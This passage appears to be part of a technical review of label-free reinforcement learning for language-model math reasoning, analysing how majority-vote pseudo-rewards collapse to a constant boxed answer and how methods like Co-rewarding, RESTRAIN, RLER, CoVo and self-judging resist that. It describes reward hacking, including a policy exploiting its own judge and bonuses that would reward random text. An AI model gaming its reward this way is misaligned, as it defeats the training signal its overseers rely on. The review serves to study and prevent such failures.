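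The training runs are too short to show whether that happens. Wilson and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, twice with each reward, and compared the updates up to step 20. By then, the model had seen 5,120 prompts once each. Shafayat and colleagues' competition model reached its peak accuracy only after 6,400 to 9,600 prompts. Entropy also rose sharply in the majority-vote run after step 15, and the analysis does not cover the cause.

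The vote did not get steadily worse during this period. Misdirection rose from 0.43 before training to 0.62 at step 10, then fell to 0.24 at step 20. Step 10 was unusual in every respect, and the paper does not explain why. Even the gold updates agreed poorly with each other at that step.

Small errors could still accumulate if they point the same way at every step. Between steps 3 and 11, errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for gold gradients. The total error grew slightly faster than a random walk. If a cosine of 0.030 persisted, the component shared across steps would make up most of the accumulated error after about 33 steps.

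That alone would probably not cause a collapse, because the gold signal accumulates faster. With the measured cosines and the error sizes at steps 10 and 20, the accumulated error would level off at 7% to 17% of the accumulated gold signal. The errors could take over only if they became more alike, or if the gold signal weakened as the model learned what it could. Both may happen in a long training run, and the available measurements do not distinguish between them.

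### Labels from a frozen model

The gradient measurements also conflict with the earlier evidence on frozen labels. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the policy's responses with the untrained model's majority answers. These frozen labels were correct for 33% of prompts, nearly the same as the current policy's votes at 35%. Yet they delivered only 63% of the gold component of the update, compared with 98% for current votes, and increased the misdirection from 0.24 to 0.29. Wilson and colleagues therefore recommend taking labels from the current policy. Shafayat and colleagues, however, found that frozen labels made training more stable with about the same accuracy.

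The loss of gold signal is real but may matter less than it seems. Most of it is shrinkage, which shortens the step, and common optimisers partly correct for this when the shrinkage is constant. The measurement also applied frozen labels to a policy that had spent 20 steps learning from its own votes. A policy trained on the frozen labels from the start would have learned to produce different answers, and the labels might have fit those answers better.

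Wilson and colleagues attribute the advantage of current labels to votes becoming more concentrated during training. Current labels may also do better because old labels can stop matching any response. If the frozen label for a prompt is 96 and none of the current rollouts ends in 96, every reward is 0 and the prompt adds nothing to the update. A current vote has a winner whenever at least one response contains an answer.

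The same property makes current labels riskier in a long training run. As a default answer spreads, current labels reward it on more prompts, while frozen labels do not. Comparing the two at a single training step would not show this difference.

The two results are compatible if current labels are better for short runs and frozen labels are safer for long ones. Testing this would require training the same model on the same prompts twice, once with each kind of label, until at least one run collapsed. Measuring how closely the errors align during training would show whether they begin to share a direction before accuracy falls.

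## Rewards changed to make a constant answer pay less

Several papers change how the reward is calculated, whereas early stopping, training on easy problems and freezing labels change when training ends or which problems and labels it uses. A simple way to test a change to the reward is to calculate what a policy would receive if it ended every response in \boxed{1}. With the plain majority vote, this policy receives the maximum reward on every prompt.

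| What earns the reward | What a policy that always answers 1 earns |
|---|---|
| Matching the plain majority vote | The maximum |
| Matching the vote on a paraphrase of the question | The maximum |
| Matching the vote of a copy of the model that changes slowly | Little at first, then the maximum once the copy also answers 1 |
| Matching any answer, weighted by its votes | The maximum |
| Matching the pooled vote of several models | The maximum if all of them answer 1 |
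| Reasoning that points steadily to its own answer | The maximum, plus a bonus for unpredictable text |
| Matching the vote, with a bonus for novelty | The full reward for the vote, plus any bonus |
| Matching a vote that favours answers confirmed by code | The maximum |
| Passing the model's own check of the answer | Almost nothing, as long as the checks are accurate |

A change to the reward can be useful even if the constant answer still earns the maximum reward, because the change may make that answer harder to reach. Such a change delays collapse, and measuring the delay requires a long training run.

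### Labels from a paraphrase

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite each training problem with different wording and a different setting but the same answer. The policy answers each version eight times. The most common answer to the rewritten problem becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and vice versa.

A policy that ignores the question gives the same answer to both versions, so it still earns the full reward. Changing the question so that its answer also changes would be a better test. For example, if a restaurant tip is changed from 20% to 10%, the total bill falls from $108 to $99, so a policy that answers 1 both times must be wrong at least once.

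Taking the label from a paraphrase slows the spread of a default answer. Suppose each of eight rollouts for a hard problem has a 10% chance of giving the answer 1, and all the other answers differ from one another. With the plain vote, the advantages of the rollouts that answer 1 add up to about +0.30 per prompt on average. If the label comes from a paraphrase with the same probabilities, the total is about +0.15. Often no rollout for the original problem gave the paraphrase's winning answer, so every reward is 0 and the prompt has no effect.

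The push towards 1 is therefore half as strong, but its direction is the same. The paraphrase mostly filters out wrong answers that are specific to one version of one problem. Wilson and colleagues found that these errors largely cancel across a batch anyway. The paraphrase doesn't filter out a default answer that wins the vote on both versions.

Consistent with this, the paraphrase method remained stable on 7,500 MATH problems but collapsed on DAPO-14k, the roughly 14,100 English problems in DAPO. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the MATH paraphrases worked better because they differed more from the originals. But the DAPO runs were also longer, at 300 to 330 steps compared with 170 to 220, and DAPO's problems are harder.

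Much of the gain in accuracy may come from the extra questions rather than from exchanging labels. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 89.8% on GSM8K after training on MATH with the plain vote. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training problems raised the score to 93.5%, and exchanging labels raised it only to 93.7%. On MATH-500, the corresponding scores were 79.8%, 80.2% and 81.2%.

### What the plain vote did in the same experiments

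Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also print a response from a model trained on the plain vote. It is another case of correct working followed by what looks like a constant answer. The problem asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model correctly finds 109/33, adds the two numbers to get 142, and then boxes 0.

They tested Qwen3-4B-Base before and after its collapse on DAPO-14k.

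| Test | Before collapse | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.4% | 2.8% |
| GSM8K | 64.1% | 4.9% |
| AMC | 40.8% | 1.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| CRUX (reasoning about programs) | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 51.1% | 50.2% |

The model lost almost all its measured ability in mathematics but scored nearly as well as before on tests that do not grade a boxed answer. This is good evidence that the collapse mainly affected the last line. By contrast, models trained to be confident in their own text also got much worse on the general-knowledge test, because their output was repetitive there too.

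### A teacher that follows slowly

The second method in *Co-rewarding* takes the vote from a separate teacher. The teacher starts as a copy of the policy, and after each step its parameters move a small part of the way towards the policy's. With α close to 1, the rule is:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × policy

The teacher answers each problem eight times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If the policy switched to answering 1 to every problem while the teacher still answered normally, it would be rewarded only on the few problems whose pseudo-label was 1. The teacher's votes would then protect against the constant answer in the same way as frozen labels.

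This protection lasts only while the teacher lags behind the policy. If both answer 1, every reward is 1 and the rewards don't push either model to change. A default answer could also spread gradually. The teacher might favor it on a few hard problems, the policy would learn it there, and the teacher would then follow the policy.

How fast the teacher follows the policy depends on α, which rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. The teacher's parameters are a weighted average, and after 300 steps on the published schedule, about a fifth of the weight is still on the untrained model. In the last quarter of that run, the teacher would close only about 4% of its distance to the policy even if the policy stopped changing. The teacher is almost frozen by then, so the end of the run is weak evidence about whether a moving teacher is safe. If the same schedule were stretched over 3,000 steps,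 the untrained model would contribute almost nothing to the final teacher.

The results on DAPO-14k are the best evidence for the method. The last method before gold rewards combines the teacher with the paraphrases.

| Model | Test | Plain vote | Paraphrase | Teacher | Both | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AMC | 40.8 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 52.9 |
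| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AMC | 50.0 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 42.8 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AMC | 17.6 | 20.9 | 19.7 | 21.8 | 25.9 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the table reports the plain majority vote's scores from before its collapse, and the teacher method still does better.

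Updating the teacher also helped. With a fixed teacher, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 78.0% on MATH-500 and 51.7% on AMC. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the fixed teacher's labels stayed around 25% accurate, while the updated teacher's labels grew steadily more accurate. Shafayat and colleagues found no clear benefit from updating labels, but they compared frozen labels with the policy's own votes, which change much faster than the updated teacher's labels.

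The teacher runs covered about 38,000 to 42,000 prompts, or roughly three passes through DAPO-14k. Training with the plain vote collapsed within the same number of steps, so the teacher did delay collapse. The runs don't show that it prevented collapse, because He and colleagues trained a smaller model with the plain vote for about 64,000 prompts without collapse just by tuning other settings.

The teacher helps less on small test sets, where the plain vote is usually stable. After training on 83 AMC problems, Qwen3-8B-Base answered each of them 64 times. Its average accuracy was 51.4% with the plain vote, 53.6% with paraphrases and 49.3% with the teacher.

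### Weighting every answer by its votes

*RESTRAIN* makes three changes to the plain vote. Each prompt has 16 rollouts.

- **Several pseudo-labels.** Every answer that appears serves as a pseudo-label in turn, and its effect on the update grows with its share of the votes.
- **A penalty for scattered answers.** If no answer gets at least three votes, all the rewards become 0 and every rollout loses 1 from its advantage.
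- **Fixed prompt weights.** Prompts on which the untrained model disagreed with itself have less influence throughout training.

If all 16 rollouts answer 1, there is only one pseudo-label and every rollout matches it. The penalty does not apply, because 1 has far more than three votes. The constant answer therefore receives the maximum reward, and all the advantages are zero.

The first change weakens the vote without reversing it. When a prompt's rollouts give only two answers, the advantages under one pseudo-label are the negatives of those under the other, so the combined advantage is the plain vote's advantage multiplied by the difference between the two pseudo-labels' weights. The weights follow a bell curve, and the best width in the experiments was 0.5. If the curve peaks at full agreement, a nine-to-seven vote has only 12% of its usual effect, but a single rollout that disagrees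 with the other 15 still gets 70% of the usual penalty.

The penalty in the second change depends on how scattered the answers are, so its average update has the unwanted side effect of making groups with at least three matching answers more likely. The policy can avoid the penalty by solving the problem or by repeating any answer. On a problem the model can't solve, 16 genuine attempts with different answers each receive a penalty of 1, while 16 rollouts that all answer "1" receive none.

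The paper presents the penalty as a way to encourage other lines of reasoning. Removing the penalty lowered the average score over six tests from 51.0% to 42.1%, and ignoring the scattered prompts gave a similar result. Raising the threshold to five or eight votes also lowered accuracy.

The prompt weights work against a default answer more directly, because such an answer is most likely to win on prompts where the other answers are scattered. With the same bell curve, a prompt whose leading answer got two of the untrained model's 16 votes counts less than a quarter as much as one whose leading answer got 14. The model cannot raise these weights later by becoming more certain.

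The average scores below are for Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on the English part of DAPO.

| Training | Average over six tests | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 68.0 | 7.9 |
| Plain vote | 42.2 | 76.3 | 8.3 |
| Plain vote, easy problems | 42.8 | 77.8 | 7.9 |
| Frozen majority labels | 43.1 | 76.9 | 12.0 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 83.0 | 17.9 |
| Gold rewards | 51.4 | 85.0 | 20.8 |

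One multiple-choice test, MMLU-STEM, accounts for about two fifths of RESTRAIN's gain over the plain vote. RESTRAIN scored 80.9% on it, compared with 59.4% for the plain vote and 73.7% for gold rewards. Without this test, RESTRAIN averages 44.9%, which is still 6.2 points above the plain vote (38.7%) but below gold rewards (46.9%).

In this comparison, training with the plain vote collapsed after about 50 steps, while RESTRAIN kept improving. RESTRAIN's analysis of wrong votes uses a model from step 510. The first change, replacing the single majority label, seems mainly responsible for delaying the collapse. When the researchers restored that label and kept the other two changes, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5%, just below the untrained model's. Training collapsed even sooner when all the answers had equal weight.

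### A vote among several models

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, train several policies at once. Their method, RLER, averages the policies' answer shares for each prompt and takes the answer with the highest average as the pseudo-label. The reward for a rollout that gives answer a is:

(1 − c) × (average share of a) + c × (1 if a is the pseudo-label, otherwise 0)

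Here c measures the group's confidence in the pseudo-label. When the policies disagree, c is low and the reward is spread over several answers. When they all answer 1, c and the average share are both 1, so every rollout gets the full reward.

Suppose one of three policies has collapsed and always answers 1, while the other two answer 108 in 60% of their rollouts and never answer 1. Averaged over the three policies, the shares are 33% for 1 and 40% for 108. If c equals the leading share, 1 earns 0.20 and 108 earns 0.64, so training with the group moves the collapsed policy away from its constant answer.

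On a harder problem, the other two policies might give 108 in only 30% of their rollouts. The average share for 108 is then 20%, and 1 becomes the pseudo-label with 33%. The answer 1 now gets a reward of 0.56, and 108 gets 0.13. A policy that always gives the same answer never splits its votes, so it can outvote two policies that still attempt to solve the problem. Each policy trains on rollouts from the whole group, so the constant answer could spread to the others.

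A group gives the most protection if its members make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues merge the policies into one model at the end of training, which suggests that the policies are closely related. Related models may well fall back on the same small number when their reasoning fails.

They motivate the method with a controlled experiment on synthetic arithmetic problems, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They added errors to gold rewards and found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, even when the total amount of error was the same. A missing reward weakens the push towards the right answer, whereas a false one also creates a push towards a wrong answer. Almost all the rewards for a constant answer are false, so they are the more harmful kind of error.

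RLER outperformed the best other method that doesn't use gold answers by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training with gold rewards. Tan and colleagues also report that it reduced all three of their measures of reward error and remained stable as they added unlabelled problems. These results show that a group makes better labels than a single policy, but the whole group could still settle on one answer.

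### Scoring the reasoning

Zhang, Yao and colleagues proposed a reward, CoVo, that depends on how the working leads to the answer. After each step of a response, a program measures how probable the policy finds each of the final answers in the group. Two numbers follow for each response:

- **Consistency** is the share of steps after which the response's own final answer is the most probable.
- **Volatility** is the position of the last step after which another answer was more probable, as a fraction of the response's length.

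In their tests, correct responses tended to have higher consistency and lower volatility. The program represents each response as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle in radians is its volatility. It adds the arrows for all responses with the same final answer and divides the length of the sum by the number of arrows.

The reward does not depend directly on the number of votes, which gives a correct minority a better chance. If two responses end in 108 with a consistency of 0.9 and six end in 96 with a consistency of 0.5, a majority vote would reward the six. Here, the two can receive up to 0.9 each and the six at most 0.5 each.

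Volatility affects the reward less than its name suggests. If all the arrows for an answer point the same way, their shared angle doesn't change the length of their sum. Even if the angles differ as much as possible, the reward is at most 12% below the average consistency.

If every rollout answers 1, there is no other answer to compare it with, so consistency is 1, volatility is 0, and the reward is at its maximum of 1. Zhang, Yao and colleagues concentrate on prompts that get at least two different answers, because prompts with unanimous answers provide little to learn from. Skipping those prompts would not move the policy away from the constant answer either.

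A single response with a different answer from the majority would probably not help. If a policy has learned to box 1 regardless of the working, 1 would be its most probable answer after every step. A response that ends in 108 would then have a consistency near 0, while those that end in 1 would have a consistency near 1.

The reward also includes a curiosity bonus, which grows as the text becomes less predictable. The bonus is meant to keep the reasoning varied, but it does not depend on whether the text makes sense. Under the formula as written, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, ordinary mathematics with an entropy of 0.3 nats per token receives a bonus of about −2.2, while near-random text with an entropy of 8 nats per token receives about +6.4. Unless the program scales the bonus down, random words followed by \boxed{1} would receive a far higher reward than a correct solution. A KL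 penalty in the training objective partly counteracts this.

The published results show no sign of such a failure. After training on unlabelled problems from the Open-Reasoner-Zero collection, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on MATH, close to the 51.8% it reached with gold rewards and GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2%, compared with 65.4% for the untrained model prompted with worked examples. A model that gave a constant answer could not reach these scores, but they were measured at one point and don't show what further training would do.

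A bonus for novelty has a similar weakness. According to *RESTRAIN*, the method EVOL-RL (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds such a bonus to encourage exploration. If the bonus applies to the reasoning while the answer is still rewarded for matching the majority, a policy can earn both rewards by writing different reasoning before each \boxed{1}. The bonus may keep the policy from settling on one line of reasoning early in training, but it does not lower the reward for agreement.

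### Checking answers with code

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses evidence from outside the policy. A second language model translates each response into a short Python program and runs it. If the output matches the response's final answer, the response counts as verified and gets several votes instead of one. Five votes worked best for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Every response whose answer matches the winner of this weighted vote gets a reward of 1.

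The check could detect a contradiction such as a model working out 142 and then boxing 0, because the program would print 142 and the response would fail. But failed responses keep their single vote, so if all of them end in 0, 0 wins and they all earn the full reward.

When each verified response counts as five votes, a group of 64 needs at least 11 verified correct responses to outvote a constant answer given by the other 53, which are unverified. A policy that gives nearly constant answers produces far fewer verified correct responses than that.

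A stricter rule would reward only verified responses. Sound working followed by a boxed 0 would then usually get no reward. But the policy could still learn to write working that leads to 0, and the rule is risky when the verifier is unreliable. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters gave the right verdict 73% to 75% of the time, but fewer than 40% of the responses it passed were correct. Ignoring all unverified responses worked less well than giving them one vote.

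The method raised accuracy over the plain vote in all 15 comparisons, across five models and three test sets. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC, and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The verifier itself scored only 1.7% on AIME, so the gains did not come simply from its own knowledge of mathematics. Using the policy as its own verifier also helped, though less for this model, which reached 16.7% on AIME.

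These runs made as many passes over each test as those of Zuo and colleagues, and the plain vote also improved accuracy in every comparison. The results therefore show that code checks produce better labels, but they don't show that the checks prevent a constant answer.

A harder test uses a logic puzzle in which the model has to work out which of two characters always tells the truth and which always lies. A solver called Z3 checks the reasoning. The plain vote lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while the checked vote raised it to 78.5%. A reliable check can evidently make a harmful vote useful when correct responses are still common enough to win.

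### Letting the model judge its own answers

He and colleagues tested a reward that does not depend on agreement. In the Countdown task, the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, it can make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 7 + 5. Checking an expression takes only a little arithmetic, even though finding one takes some searching.

The policy writes an expression, and the same model then judges it using a separate prompt. The reward is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". Always answering 1 fails this check because it doesn't use all the numbers, and any other fixed expression fails on nearly every problem. As long as the verdicts are accurate, a constant answer receives almost no reward, even if every rollout gives it. A single correct expression in the group would receive a reward of 1 and have a positive advantage.

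The policy and the judge share parameters, which is the method's weak point. Training rewards the policy for expressions that the judge accepts, so the policy may learn to produce expressions that the judge wrongly accepts. The updates may also change how the model judges. If the judge came to accept every expression, the constant answer would again earn the maximum reward.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 problems and tested them on another 1,000. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, which they attribute to the policy trying to exploit the judge. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of truly correct expressions kept rising.

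The recovery is encouraging, because reward accuracy did not recover in the majority-vote runs. But a level just above 50% would be little better than chance for a yes-or-no verdict. If the errors were random and 60% of the verdicts were right, the average update would be only a fifth as strong as with gold rewards. The steady improvement suggests that the wrong verdicts did not consistently favour one bad kind of answer.

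The result also depends on how well the model follows instructions. The base version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned with only one of two judging prompts, the one that told it not to look for its own solution and to reject anything that was not a valid expression. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

He and colleagues compared this reward with gold rewards and with a reward for confidence, which did much worse. They did not compare it with a majority vote. Countdown is also an unusually favourable task, since a short program can check every expression perfectly without an answer key. On the competition problems where models collapsed, checking a final answer can be nearly as hard as finding it, and a model that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer.
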